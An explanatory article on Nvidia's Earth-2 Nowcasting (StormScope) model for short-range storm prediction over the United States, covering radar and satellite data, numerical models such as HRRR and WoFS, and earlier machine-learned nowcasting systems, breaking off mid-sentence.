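# Earth-2 Nowcasting: Nvidia's generative model for short-range storm prediction over the United States

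## Why storms are hard to forecast a few hours ahead

Earth-2 Nowcasting is a weather model that the chip maker Nvidia released on 26 January 2026. It forecasts clouds, rain and storms over the contiguous United States for the next few hours, a task that meteorologists call nowcasting. Its architecture, StormScope, is a neural network that learned from several years of satellite images and radar maps how storms develop, and it contains no equations for atmospheric physics. *Learning Accurate Storm-Scale Evolution from Observations* (Pathak, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) first described StormScope in January, on a 6 km grid. A revision on 2 November used a 3 km grid and added lightning data.

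Thunderstorms make the next few hours hard to forecast. A forecast that misplaces tomorrow's cold front by 50 km can still be useful, but the same error puts a hailstorm over the wrong town. Forecasters have long had two methods for this range. They can extrapolate the latest radar image along its present motion, or they can simulate the weather from physical laws on a supercomputer. Extrapolation stops being useful after an hour or two, and simulation is weakest just after the start. Both weaknesses come from how storms form and decay.

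### How a thunderstorm grows and decays

A storm begins when something such as a front, a mountain slope or the cold outflow of an older storm lifts warm, moist air off the ground. As the air rises, it expands and cools, and its vapour condenses, releasing heat. If the surrounding air is cold enough, the heated air stays buoyant and keeps accelerating. At 10 metres per second, a common updraft speed in an ordinary storm, it climbs 10 km in about 17 minutes. Drops and ice particles grow on the way up until the updraft can no longer hold them.

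The rain then begins to destroy the storm. Falling drops drag air down, and some evaporate and cool it. This cold air hits the ground, spreads out and cuts off the updraft's supply of warm air. An ordinary cell (one updraft and its rain) goes through its whole life cycle in roughly 30 to 60 minutes, and Pathak and colleagues note that a cell can grow or die within 15 minutes.

Some storms last longer. Where the wind changes strongly with height, the rain falls to one side of the updraft instead of through it, and a single rotating storm, called a supercell, can last for hours. Elsewhere, the cold outflow lifts fresh air along its edge and sets off new cells as the old ones collapse, so a line or cluster of storms lasts longer than any cell in it. A forecaster may therefore be quite sure in the afternoon that storms will cross Kansas by night, but not know which county will have hail at 7:40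 p.m.

Whether an updraft breaks through can depend on differences in humidity or wind too small or too local for any instrument network to measure. Small errors in the starting state take days to spoil a forecast of lows and fronts, which are a thousand kilometres across. At the scale of storms, according to Pathak and colleagues, error growth saturates within hours. After that, the forecast pattern of cells resembles the real one no more than it resembles any other pattern the day's weather could have produced, so the exact placement of cells is predictable for a few hours at best.

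Because storms are hard to predict, forecasters prefer a set of forecasts, called an ensemble, to a single one. They start each forecast, or member, from a slightly different state, or vary the model a little, so that the results diverge. If 9 of 18 members predict a storm over a town at six o'clock, the estimated chance is 50 per cent, provided that the ensemble's spread matches its real errors. Many ensembles spread too little, which makes their probabilities look more certain than they should.

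### What radar and satellites measure

A weather radar sends out microwave pulses and measures how much of each pulse rain, snow and hail reflect back. Echo strength rises steeply with drop size. The reflectivity factor Z is the sum of the sixth powers of the diameters of the drops in a cubic metre of air, so one 4 mm drop returns as much as 64 drops of 2 mm. Because Z spans many orders of magnitude, meteorologists use a logarithmic scale, dBZ = 10 · log₁₀ Z, with Z in mm⁶ per m³, so an increase of 10 dBZ means an echo ten times as strong.

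A long-established formula, Z = 200 · R^1.6, converts radar reflectivity Z into a rain rate R in millimetres per hour. At 20 dBZ it gives about 0.6 mm an hour, which is light rain. At 40 dBZ, the level Pathak and colleagues usually use as their threshold for a storm, it gives about 12 mm an hour, which is a downpour. At 55 dBZ it gives about 100 mm an hour, but the formula is unreliable at that level because an echo that strong usually indicates hail.

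A single radar gives only a partial view because mountains block its beam and the Earth curves away beneath it. At a distance of 200 km, the lowest beam is about 4 km above the ground. The Multi-Radar/Multi-Sensor system (MRMS), run by the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), merges data from the country's roughly 160 weather radars and some others into a single map with a 1 km grid, updated every two minutes. Its products include composite reflectivity, the strongest echo at any height above a point, and base reflectivity, the echo at the lowest altitude. Most tests of storm forecasts over the United States, including those of StormScope, use MRMS as the reference.

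Radar detects a storm only after rain or ice has formed in it, which is a serious limitation for nowcasting. Satellites can detect the cloud earlier. The GOES satellites orbit about 36,000 km above the equator in step with the Earth's rotation, so each always views the same side of the globe. Their main instrument, the Advanced Baseline Imager, records 16 bands of visible and infrared light and scans the contiguous United States every five minutes. The visible bands show cloud texture, but only by day. An infrared band near 10 µm gives the temperature of cloud tops, and rapid cooling indicates that a top is rising quickly. Other bands, between 6 and 7.5 µm, respond to water vapour at different heights. They provide a humidity profile only where no cloud blocks the view. Even there, Pathak and colleagues acknowledge, they constrain temperature and humidity much more loosely than the instruments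 on polar-orbiting satellites do.

GOES also carries the Geostationary Lightning Mapper, which works like a camera that takes about 500 frames a second in a narrow near-infrared band where lightning is bright. This lets it count flashes day and night, over land and sea, in pixels about 8 km wide or somewhat larger. Charge builds up in a cloud when an updraft throws ice particles and soft hail against each other, so a sudden rise in the flash count is a sign that the updraft is strengthening, often some minutes before the worst weather reaches the ground.

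### Extrapolation: moving the echoes along

The simplest forecast takes the latest radar map and slides it forward. To do so a program first has to find out how the echoes are moving, and it borrows a technique from computer vision called optical flow, which compares successive images and looks for the motion that best carries one into the next. Its basic equation, for an echo R and a motion with components u and v, is

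∂R/∂t + u · ∂R/∂x + v · ∂R/∂y = 0.

One equation cannot determine two unknowns at each point, so the program also assumes that neighbouring points move in nearly the same way. Once it has the motion v, it forecasts each point at lead time τ (how far ahead the forecast looks) by taking the value upstream on the map at time t: R(x, t + τ) = R(x − vτ, t).

The method's weakness is the zero on the right-hand side of the first equation, which amounts to assuming that echoes move but do not otherwise change. Errors in the estimated motion are tolerable at first. If a storm travels at 60 km an hour and the estimate is 10 per cent off, the forecast misplaces it by 3 km after half an hour and by 12 km after two hours. But by then many of the cells on the original map have died out and others have formed where the map showed nothing. A better estimate of motion would not predict either change.

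pySTEPS, a free software library that researchers commonly use as a yardstick, handles this more cleverly than plain sliding. It splits the rain map into layers by size, from features hundreds of kilometres across down to a few kilometres, because the large ones last longer. As the forecast proceeds it gradually replaces the detail that has become unpredictable with random noise of the same statistical texture. Running it repeatedly with different noise produces an ensemble. The noise can strengthen an echo in one place and weaken it in another, so that the maps keep looking like rain and the spread is more honest, but it carries no information about where the next storm will really form. Pathak and colleagues describe methods of this family as cheap to run and as degrading rapidly beyond one to two hours.

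### Numerical models: computing the storm

A numerical weather model can simulate a storm forming in clear air because it includes the physics of how storms form. It divides the atmosphere into boxes, stores the wind, temperature, pressure and moisture of each, and computes how they change in steps of a few seconds to tens of seconds. With boxes about 3 km wide, the model represents large updrafts directly, though only coarsely.

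Such a model needs a value for every variable in every box before it can start, and nobody measures most of them. Data assimilation fills them in by correcting a recent model forecast with new observations. In its usual form,

x_a = x_b + K · (y − H(x_b)),

x_b is the earlier forecast, y the observations, and x_a the corrected state from which the next forecast starts. H works out what the instruments would have measured if the forecast were true. K sets how far to trust the difference: if the model has 24 °C where a thermometer reads 26 °C, and both are equally reliable, the corrected value is 25 °C.

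Unlike a thermometer, radar mostly doesn't measure the variables that a weather model uses. It measures the echo of rain and the speed of that rain towards or away from the dish, while the model also needs the temperature, humidity and full wind around the storm. A common way to estimate these is an ensemble Kalman filter, which runs several dozen slightly different copies of the model side by side. If the copies with stronger echoes at some spot also have moister air beneath, the filter raises the humidity there whenever the radar shows more rain than expected. This works, but a few dozen copies are a small sample from which to estimate relations between millions of numbers, and the filter has almost no information for adding a storm that appears on radar but in none of the copies. Pathak and colleagues argue that assimilation, the process of combining observations with a model, has lagged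 at the scale of storms behind its counterpart in global forecasting for such reasons.

Cloud physics is a second source of error. A 3 km box is about a million times as wide as a large raindrop, so the model cannot follow individual drops, snowflakes and hailstones. It uses simplified formulas for how they form, collide, melt and evaporate. Several competing sets of formulas exist, and the choice among them changes how strong the simulated storms become and how fast they move. Newer models have this problem too. *RRFS/REFS Webinar* (Pyle, 2026), a user briefing on the Weather Service's newest storm-scale model, the Rapid Refresh Forecast System (RRFS), reported that the model sometimes set off storms too early or made them too intense, and that it predicted too much rain in heavy-rain events. In one case from 8 May 2024, its echoes along the Tennessee-Kentucky border were clearly stronger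 than those in MRMS only three hours into the forecast. The agency's planned fix includes replacing the part of the model that solves the equations of motion.

The last difficulty is spin-up, the period of some tens of minutes that a model needs to settle after it starts. The corrected starting state combines a forecast with measurements, and it does not quite satisfy the model's equations. For instance, it may contain rain without the updraft needed to sustain it, and the rain then falls out before the model has developed a circulation. This hardly matters in a global forecast, which remains useful long after the disturbance dies away. But settling may take up a good part of a storm cell's lifetime, so it overlaps with the period when a storm forecast is useful. Modellers smooth the starting state to reduce the disturbance, but Pathak and colleagues point out that the forecast then often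 begins from something other than the best available estimate of the weather at that moment. Extrapolation avoids this problem because it starts from the observed echoes exactly as they are.

### HRRR and WoFS

StormScope's developers tested its January version against one American weather model and its November version against another. One of these models, the High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR), covers the contiguous United States every hour, with a separate run for Alaska. The other, the Warn-on-Forecast System (WoFS), covers a much smaller area more intensively. *Spring Forecasting Experiment 2025* (Clark, Jirak and colleagues, 2025), the operations plan for a yearly trial of storm forecasts in Norman, Oklahoma, describes how both were configured.

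| | HRRR | WoFS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid spacing | 3 km, 50 levels | 3 km, 50 levels |
| Domain | Contiguous United States | 900 × 900 km, placed where forecasters expect severe storms |
| New forecast | Every hour | Every 30 minutes |
| Forecasts per start | 1 | 18 members |
| Range | 48 hours four times a day, otherwise 18 hours | 6 hours from each full hour, 3 hours from each half hour |

WoFS runs 36 copies of its model and updates them with observations every 15 minutes. Most of its data come from MRMS reflectivity, Doppler velocities and the GOES imager. It also uses radar "zeroes", places where the radar found no rain, to help remove storms that exist only in the model. All the copies use the same cloud formulas but differ in their starting states and in how they treat radiation and the turbulent air near the ground. Clark and colleagues explain that these differences are meant to widen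 the spread of the forecasts.

Operators can start WoFS at four set times of day rather than running it around the clock. They choose its domain based on the national outlook for severe storms, and can open a second domain when two separate regions are at risk. The first forecast comes two hours after the start, once the model has assimilated several rounds of radar data. WoFS also depends on HRRR, a larger related model. An ensemble from HRRR's assimilation system supplies its initial state, and an HRRR forecast supplies the weather that flows in across the edges of the domain.

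HRRR is still in service in late 2026. RRFS went into operation on 3 November, and NOAA presented it as the replacement for "a patchwork of aging regional systems", but HRRR is not one of them. The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-48* (2026) lists four older systems for replacement and keeps HRRR, which contributes two members to the new RRFS ensemble over the contiguous United States and Alaska. (The notice gives RRFS a range of 84 hours, and HRRR's range is 48 hours. NOAA's announcement gives exactly double those figures, seven days and four days.) The agency had meant to retire HRRR as well but, by Pyle's account, dropped that plan in 2023. HRRR had its last major upgrade in December 2020 and will stay frozen until a later version of RRFS replaces it, possibly in 2028.

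Forecasters still use HRRR every day, and although its design is six years old, it is still a demanding model to test against. In the 2025 evaluation, RRFS did about as well as the existing storm-scale models on most measures of the storm environment, which suggests that HRRR has not fallen far behind despite six years of development elsewhere.

The status of WoFS is less settled. NOAA's National Severe Storms Laboratory (NSSL) in Norman has been developing it since 2009, and National Weather Service forecasters have tried it out since 2017. According to NSSL's *2025 In a Flash*, the laboratory handed it to the Weather Service in 2025 "in a demonstration capacity". The Weather Service's *Warn-on-Forecast Project* lists real-time demonstrations scheduled from April 2025 to September 2026, ending with a written concept of how the system would work in operations.

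WoFS had no operational computer to run on, because it runs in the cloud and the Weather Service ran its operational models on its own two supercomputers. On 27 July 2026, MeriTalk reported, NOAA announced that it would move its operational forecasting to Google Cloud through 2027. In FedScoop's *NWS transition to cloud supercomputing could help fuel AI weather prediction*, Richard Bandy, director of the Weather Service's Meteorological Development Laboratory, said that the move removes this obstacle and that the agency now sees "a path in the future" to making such systems operational. The agency expects the full-scale cloud environment by the start of 2027. On that timetable, WoFS would still be a demonstration system at the end of 2026.

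In their November paper, Pathak and colleagues call WoFS "forthcoming operational" in one place and treat it as the operational state of the art in another. Only the first description is accurate, because WoFS is not yet operational. Whether it is the state of the art seems to depend on which system it is compared with. According to a note in Pyle's slides, an ensemble built from successive HRRR and RRFS runs was rated higher than WoFS throughout a forecasting experiment. Those ratings were of an ensemble's usefulness, though, and don't replace measured scores on individual storms in the first hours, which the laboratory built WoFS to forecast. A second version is in preparation, and according to NOAA's *NWS launches Warn-on-Forecast System Demonstration Project*, it will use the same new model core that the agency has chosen for the future RRFS.

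## Machine-learned storm forecasts from 2020 to 2025

Neural networks gave meteorologists a third method besides extrapolation and simulation. Some developers trained them on archives of radar and satellite images. Others trained them on the output of HRRR or WoFS, so that they could imitate a numerical model but run much faster. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026), the November paper on StormScope, has authors from both groups. Suman Ravuri was first author of the paper on DeepMind's radar model DGMR, Jaideep Pathak was first author of the paper on Nvidia's imitation of HRRR, and Corey Potvin of NSSL helped build an imitation of WoFS.

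### Why early networks blurred the rain

The first neural networks for radar forecasting predicted light rain well but blurred storms, because developers trained them to minimise the average error at each point of the map. Suppose that a downpour of 40 mm an hour will hit one of two neighbouring towns, with equal chances. A forecast that picks one town has a squared error of zero half the time and of 40² + 40² = 3,200 the other half, or 1,600 on average. A forecast of 20 mm an hour in both towns has a squared error of 20² + 20² = 800 every time. Training therefore favours the second forecast, even though 20 mm an hour will not fall in either town.

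A network can avoid this problem either by giving a probability for each rain rate at each place or by using random numbers to generate several complete, sharp maps, each showing one way the weather might develop.

### Google's MetNet models: a probability at each place

*MetNet* (Sønderby, Espeholt and colleagues, 2020) describes a Google network that forecasts rain from the previous 90 minutes of MRMS radar maps and all 16 GOES bands. For each square kilometre, it divides possible rain rates into 512 bins and assigns a probability to each. The lead time is one of the inputs, so the network can produce a map for 6 p.m. without first producing one for 5 p.m. Because rain moves about 1 km a minute, the network needs data from a square 1,024 km wide to forecast a square 64 km wide eight hours ahead.

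MetNet beat HRRR for 400 minutes at a threshold of 0.2 mm an hour, for 440 minutes at 1 mm and for the full 480 minutes at 2 mm. The measure was the F1 score, a close relative of the more common Critical Success Index:

CSI = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms).

A perfect forecast has a CSI of 1, and correct forecasts of dry weather do not count toward the score. F1 is the same ratio with the hits counted twice.

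MetNet-2 extended the range to 12 hours. Its inputs also included HRRR's starting state, which supplied the temperature, pressure and wind that radar doesn't measure, but not HRRR's forecast. *Skillful Twelve Hour Precipitation Forecasts using Large Context Neural Networks* (Espeholt, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) reported that, for rain of at least 2 mm an hour, MetNet-2 had a CSI of 0.36 at two hours and 0.22 at ten, compared with 0.16 and 0.14 for HRRR.

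Those figures somewhat overstate MetNet-2's advantage. HRRR predicts a single location for each storm, while MetNet-2 gives probabilities, and its developers could choose the cut-off that gave the best CSI. They also trained a second network, whose only weather data was HRRR's forecast, to correct that forecast and turn it into probabilities. This raised HRRR's score at two hours to 0.26, closing half the gap with MetNet-2. At ten hours the corrected HRRR scored 0.24, ahead of MetNet-2. A hybrid that received both the observations and HRRR's forecasts scored 0.36 at two hours, the same as MetNet-2 by itself, and 0.26 at ten. Adding HRRR's forecasts to the observations therefore improved the predictions only after the first hours.

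MetNet-3 forecast up to 24 hours ahead and added temperature, dew point and wind, which it learned from only 942 weather stations. Its developers left some stations out of the input during training but trained the network to predict their values, so it learned to estimate conditions in places without instruments. In *Deep Learning for Day Forecasts from Sparse Observations* (2023), Andrychowicz, Espeholt and colleagues reported that it beat HRRR and a 50-member ensemble from the European weather centre ECMWF over the full 24 hours. For rain rate, they based this mainly on the Continuous Ranked Probability Score (CRPS), which compares the full forecast distribution with the observed value. This measure puts a single run such as HRRR's at a disadvantage because it has no spread. MetNet-3 still used HRRR's starting state as input.

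Google designed its next system, Global MetNet, so that it can run without ground radar input, because most of the world has no ground radar. *An Operational Deep Learning System for Satellite-Based High-Resolution Global Nowcasting* (Agrawal, Hassen and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which uses images from geostationary satellites and data from ECMWF's global model. It forecasts rain up to 12 hours ahead on a 5 km grid, in steps of 15 minutes. Its main training target was rainfall measured by an orbiting radar, which passes over the same place only about every two and a half days. Ground radars in the United States, Europe and Japan supplied further targets.

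Measured against MRMS, Global MetNet had a higher CSI than HRRR at every lead time and at all rain rates from 0.2 to 25 mm an hour. The test allowed for delivery time, which is about an hour for HRRR and under a minute for Google's model. Agrawal and colleagues also used the Fractions Skill Score (FSS), which compares how much of a neighbourhood the rain covers in the forecast and in reality, so a storm forecast a few kilometres out of place still counts as a partial match. Global MetNet scored higher in small neighbourhoods, but HRRR scored higher in neighbourhoods 1° wide, or roughly 100 km. The developers attribute this to HRRR placing large weather systems well without getting the rain inside them right. Global MetNet forecast heavy rain too often, partly because they had tuned it for CSI. The model already supplies forecasts to millions of people through Google Search.

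### DGMR and NowcastNet: whole storm sequences

Separate probabilities for each place don't show how the weather in those places is related. If two towns each have a 50 per cent chance of a downpour, a single storm may be about to hit one town or the other, or a line of storms may hit both or neither. Both cases produce the same probability map, but different amounts of total rain in a river that drains both towns.

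DeepMind and the UK's Met Office built DGMR, the Deep Generative Model of Radar, to generate complete sequences of radar maps. It takes four maps covering 20 minutes and generates 18 more, up to 90 minutes ahead, on a 1 km grid. Ravuri, Lenc and colleagues (2021), in *Skillful Precipitation Nowcasting using Deep Generative Models of Radar*, trained it as a generative adversarial network. A generator turns random numbers into maps, while other networks, called discriminators, learn to distinguish those maps from real ones. Training adjusts the generator to make its maps harder to distinguish. One discriminator used single maps to detect blur, and the other used sequences to detect jumps between maps. With these two alone, DGMR was only about as accurate as assuming that the rain stays where it is. The team therefore added a penalty for differences between the average of several generated forecasts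 and the observed rain.

Ravuri and colleagues compared DGMR with pySTEPS, a plain network called a U-Net, and a radar-only version of MetNet. The three networks had similar CSI, which did not reflect differences in the detail of their maps or the quality of their probabilities. At 90 minutes, the U-Net's maps held no more detail than radar data averaged over 32 km, and the MetNet version's held no more than data averaged over 16 km, while DGMR kept the texture of real radar. For rain over areas of 4 km by 4 km or larger, the MetNet version's probabilities were the worst of all, as expected from a method that treats each place separately.

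In a blind comparison, 56 Met Office forecasters ranked DGMR above pySTEPS and the MetNet version in 88 per cent of cases with medium rain and 89 per cent with heavy rain. DGMR is still a common benchmark, though often in its original version, trained on UK data. *IRENE* (2026), a paper on nowcasting over Italy, used that version unchanged and warned that DGMR's scores measured how well the model transfers to a new region, not how good its design is.

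NowcastNet, from Tsinghua University and the China Meteorological Administration, brought back the physics of extrapolation. Its starting point is the equation for moving echoes, with one change:

∂x/∂t + (v · ∇)x = s.

Here x is the rain rate, v its motion, and s the growth or decay that plain extrapolation sets to zero. NowcastNet's evolution network predicts v and s for every step up to three hours ahead. *Skilful nowcasting of extreme precipitation with NowcastNet* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2023) restricts this network to features of about 20 km and larger, because smaller ones soon become unpredictable with this method. A second, generative network, trained against a discriminator as in DGMR, adds detail down to 1 or 2 km.

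In a comparison with pySTEPS, DGMR and a network that the Chinese weather service uses, 62 Chinese meteorologists ranked NowcastNet first in 71 per cent of cases. When they chose without knowing the outcome, as forecasters on duty must, they ranked it first for 71.9 per cent of American events and 64.4 per cent of Chinese ones. Zhang and colleagues found that storms faded too quickly in DGMR's forecasts. NowcastNet shares DGMR's main limitation, which is that it uses only radar data and so cannot detect a cloud that has not yet begun to rain. StormScope's developers later chose NowcastNet as the machine-learned model to compare with their November version.

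By then, other researchers were replacing adversarial networks with diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a plausible map remains. *Latent diffusion models for generative precipitation nowcasting with accurate uncertainty quantification* (2023) applied diffusion to radar data and compared the results mainly with DGMR's. *Four-hour thunderstorm nowcasting using a deep diffusion model of satellite data* (2024) applied it to satellite images.

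### StormCast, WoFSCast and HRRRCast: imitating the numerical models

Networks that imitate global weather models learn from decades of consistent records of the atmosphere. No such records exist at the scale of single thunderstorms, so developers trained their storm networks on the archives of HRRR and WoFS.

Nvidia's StormCast was trained on three and a half years of HRRR data over the central United States. It predicts 99 variables on HRRR's 3 km grid, including wind, temperature and humidity at many heights, and advances one hour at a time. A small storm can form and disappear within an hour, so a plain network would blur everything smaller than 10 to 20 km. Pathak, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Kilometer-Scale Convection Allowing Model Emulation using Generative Diffusion Modeling*, split each step in two. One network predicts the average outcome μ, a diffusion model generates the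 missing detail r, and the new state is μ + r. This state and the large-scale weather from a global model are the input for the next hour. The generated storms had moist updrafts with pools of cold air beneath them, in roughly the physically correct places.

The team tested 135 forecasts from May and June 2024 against MRMS. For echoes of at least 20 dBZ, a combination of five StormCast runs had a higher FSS than HRRR for three hours in neighbourhoods of 45 km, and for five hours in neighbourhoods of 15 km. At 30 dBZ the combination scored about the same as HRRR, although single runs did worse, and at 40 dBZ neither model had useful skill. Pathak, Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that comparing five runs with one was uneven, and presented the result as a sign of what ensembles that need little computing power could offer.

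WoFSCast imitates WoFS. Montgomery Flora and Corey Potvin adapted GraphCast, Google's global weather network, to the 900 km WoFS domain and trained it on archived WoFS forecasts with output every five minutes. According to their paper, *WoFSCast*, it reproduced 70 to 80 per cent of the storms in WoFS forecasts up to two hours ahead. Against real storms, its CSI was similar to that of WoFS, and it gave fewer false alarms. In a summary for NOAA, *WoFSCast: A GraphCast-based emulator for the Warn-on-Forecast System*, Potvin, Flora and colleagues report that it produces an 18-member, six-hour forecast in about 30 seconds on one graphics processor. WoFS takes about ten minutes on some 1,100 conventional processors.

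NOAA's HRRRCast covers the whole contiguous United States, but on a 6 km grid. Abdi, Jankov and colleagues (2025), in *HRRRCast*, trained one diffusion model to forecast one, three or six hours ahead in a single step, so a long forecast needs fewer steps and accumulates less error. They also gave it a global model's forecast for the hour it was predicting, whereas StormCast had received only the current state. On single grid cells, HRRRCast had a higher FSS than HRRR up to 48 hours ahead at 20 dBZ and up to seven hours ahead at 30 dBZ. At 40 dBZ HRRR scored slightly higher, though no model had usable skill.

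The 48-hour figure overstates HRRRCast's skill. At the scale of single cells, no model reached the level that Abdi and colleagues call usable, even at 20 dBZ. Without the global model, HRRRCast's skill fell rapidly after six hours, so much of the long-range result came from adding detail to the global model's forecast. The team also scored both models mainly against HRRR's own analyses, the kind of data they had used to train HRRRCast, although they saw no significant difference between these analyses and MRMS. A follow-up, *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026), reported substantial gains from training on the full 3 km grid, but still found errors at the scale of storms.

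### Why an imitator inherits errors

Let E be the imitator's forecast, M the output of the model it learned from, and T the true weather. Then

E − T = (E − M) + (M − T).

Training reduces the network's error relative to the numerical model, but not the numerical model's own error. If the numerical model makes hail cores too strong, a network that imitates it perfectly will too. *Machine Learning Estimation of Maximum Vertical Velocity from Radar* (2023), about a network trained on WoFS output, acknowledged that simulated updrafts are imperfect and that the choice of cloud formulas can bias the simulated echoes. The two errors may partly cancel, which is perhaps why WoFSCast had fewer false alarms than WoFS.

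HRRRCast's developers reduced the problem by training the network on HRRR's analyses, which HRRR corrects with observations, instead of on its forecasts. Abdi and colleagues note that the analyses can still miss or misrepresent storms, and suspect that this weakens the network's performance at 40 dBZ. Andrychowicz and colleagues also found that temperatures in HRRR's starting states differed from weather station measurements by 0.9 °C on average, at times more than MetNet-3's forecasts did.

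The starting state also limits StormCast when it runs. StormCast needs wind, temperature and humidity throughout the storm, which only HRRR's data assimilation supplies, so it cannot start from a radar image. If the assimilation has missed a storm, StormCast starts without it. HRRR's starting state also arrives about 55 minutes after the observations, so computing the forecast in seconds removes only the last part of the delay.

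### What remained to be done

Before StormScope appeared, six of these systems had been reported to forecast precipitation better than HRRR. DGMR and NowcastNet had been tested mainly against extrapolation and other networks, and WoFSCast against WoFS.

| System | Output | Numerical model it draws on | Reported lead over HRRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetNet (2020) | Probability at each place | None | F1: 400 to 480 minutes, depending on rain rate |
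| MetNet-2 (2021) | Probability at each place | HRRR starting state | CSI: 12 hours |
| MetNet-3 (2023) | Probability at each place | HRRR starting state | CRPS: 24 hours |
| StormCast (2024) | Whole maps | HRRR for training and start, global model | FSS at 20 dBZ: 3 to 5 hours |
| HRRRCast (2025) | Whole maps | HRRR for training and start, global model | FSS: 48 hours at 20 dBZ, 7 hours at 30 dBZ |
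| Global MetNet (2025) | Probability at each place | Global model | CSI: 12 hours |

Machine-learned forecasts had therefore already beaten HRRR by January 2026, and the original MetNet had done so without any numerical model. But the two systems in the table that generate whole maps both depended on HRRR and outperformed it only for weak radar echoes. By the usual conversion, 30 dBZ corresponds to less than 3 mm of rain an hour, which is too light to count as a storm.

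NowcastNet and DGMR learned whole sequences from radar alone, so the November paper is wrong about them when it describes earlier machine-learning methods at this scale, including NowcastNet, as trained on a mixture of observations and numerical models. StormScope's developers set out to fill a narrower gap than this description suggests. They wanted to generate complete sequences of storms over the whole country from satellite and radar images together, without using a storm-scale numerical model in training or for the starting state.

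## What Nvidia released in January 2026

Nvidia presented StormScope, under the product name Earth-2 Nowcasting, on 26 January 2026 at the annual meeting of the American Meteorological Society in Houston. It was one of three new models in Earth-2, the company's collection of weather and climate software. The other two were Earth-2 Medium Range, which forecasts global weather up to 15 days ahead, and Earth-2 Global Data Assimilation, which estimates the current state of the atmosphere. Nvidia promised to release Global Data Assimilation later in the year.

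Nvidia said that Earth-2 Nowcasting turns "country-scale forecasts into kilometer-resolution, zero- to six-hour predictions of local storms" within minutes, and that it was the first model to beat physics-based ones at short-term rain forecasts. Fierce Sensors' *Nvidia's new AI models enhance weather forecasting* repeated the misleading phrase about country-scale forecasts, and Meteorological Technology International called the model's output kilometre-scale, which is also misleading.

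CorrDiff, an older Earth-2 model that Nvidia described separately in the same announcement, is the model that turns a coarse forecast into a detailed one. It takes a coarse forecast for 6 p.m. and generates a plausible detailed map for the same time. StormScope takes satellite and radar images from 5 p.m. and generates the images that the instruments might record at 6 p.m. If a global model has missed a storm over Kansas, the storm is absent from CorrDiff's input but appears in the radar map that StormScope starts from. Elsewhere in the announcement, Nvidia correctly wrote that StormScope directly predicts satellite and radar imagery, and Nvidia's product page uses similar words. One of StormScope's two modes also takes in a field from a coarse global forecast, but only to supplement the images.

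The January version that Pathak and colleagues tested has a 6 km grid, twice as coarse as HRRR's in each direction. Each cell covers 36 km², so a storm 10 km across fills only two or three. Meteorologists, including Pathak and colleagues, often use "kilometre-scale" for any grid of a few kilometres, but most readers of a press release would take "kilometer-resolution" to mean a grid of about 1 km.

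Nvidia trained one model on a 3 km grid. Pathak and colleagues used it to show that several graphics processors can together process a map too large for one processor's memory. The model forecasts satellite images but not radar maps, and they reported no accuracy scores for it.

### The published files

StormScope has two branches, which Nvidia trained separately. The satellite branch forecasts GOES images. The radar branch forecasts the MRMS radar map and uses the satellite images as an additional input. The satellite branch does not need radar, so it can run by itself where no radar exists.

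Nvidia published the trained networks on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. To run them, users need Earth2Studio, Nvidia's Python package for weather models, which added both branches in version 0.12.0, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Earth2Studio*. Nvidia's documentation page *StormScopeGOES* lists four variants of the satellite branch. One uses hourly steps on a 6 km grid, and the other three use 10-minute steps, two on a 6 km grid and one on a 3 km grid. For the radar branch, Nvidia's *earth2studio.models.px.StormScopeMRMS* lists only 6 km variants, one with hourly steps and one with 10-minute steps.

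Nvidia's worked example, *StormScope Satellite and Radar Nowcasting*, downloads the hourly variants of both branches. Each variant consists of two networks of about 740 MB each, so the full download is about 3 GB. The example then fetches all its input data (the satellite images, the radar map and the global forecast) from NOAA's public archives.

The code for Nvidia's *Earth2Studio* is under the Apache License 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and sell it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Nvidia would license the models for commercial and non-commercial use. Nvidia has also added the StormScope architecture to PhysicsNeMo, its library for training such networks, so that others can train versions on their own data. Nvidia's *Colorado State University Develops Real-Time Hailstorm Forecasting Model Using StormScope* describes one such version, trained on radar data from Colorado and Wyoming.

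The January files cover only the contiguous United States. Nvidia (2026) suggested in a launch-day post that the method would also work in other regions with similar satellites. Six months later, the company published a model for the area that Europe's Meteosat satellite observes. According to Nvidia's *PhysicsNeMo Checkpoints* (2026), this model forecasts 16 satellite channels on a grid as fine as 2 km but does not produce a radar map. It has its own licence, the Linux Foundation's OpenMDW 1.1.

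### Satellite channels and radar

StormScope uses eight of the 16 bands that the GOES imager records. It takes them as input and also forecasts them.

| Channel | Wavelength | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.47 µm | Cloud, haze and smoke by day |
| Red | 0.64 µm | Fine texture of cloud by day |
| "Veggie" | 0.86 µm | Cloud by day, and land against water, because plants reflect this light strongly |
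| Shortwave window | 3.90 µm | Fog and low cloud at night, size of cloud particles by day |
| Upper-level water vapour | 6.19 µm | Humidity at a height of about 8 km |
| Mid-level water vapour | 6.95 µm | Humidity at about 6 km |
| Lower-level water vapour | 7.34 µm | Humidity at about 4 km |
| Clean longwave window | 10.35 µm | Temperature of cloud tops, or of the ground under a clear sky |

The three water vapour channels detect vapour at different heights because it absorbs some wavelengths more strongly than others. At 6.19 µm, vapour absorbs nearly all the radiation from below, so the satellite receives radiation from high up. At 7.34 µm, it receives radiation from further down. The heights in the table are typical of clear, average air, and they rise when the air is moister. Even the lowest is well above the layer that feeds most storms, which usually lies within 1 or 2 km of the ground.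 Forecasters can estimate the moisture in that layer by comparing the 10.35 µm channel with one at 12.3 µm, which StormScope does not use.

The 10.35 µm channel is the most direct indicator of storms that have already formed. Pathak and colleagues treat cloud tops colder than 235 K (−38 °C) as relevant to storms.

Satellite and radar place the same storm at slightly different points. GOES-East, the satellite that supplies the images, is above the equator at about 75° W and views the United States at a slant. A cloud top at height h therefore appears too far from the satellite by about

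d = h · tan α,

where α is the angle between the vertical and the line to the satellite. Over Kansas α is about 50°, so a cloud top at 12 km appears about 14 km too far to the north-west, more than two grid cells away from the radar echo below it. The error is larger on the west coast. Pathak and colleagues did not correct for it and list it as a matter for later work. Because the shift is much the same for every tall storm in a given place, the network may have learned to allow for some of it.

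The radar branch's only radar input is MRMS composite reflectivity. Unlike WoFS, it does not use Doppler velocities, so it has no direct measurement of wind or rotation inside a storm.

Both branches also receive the latitude and longitude of each cell and the cosine of the sun's angle from the vertical:

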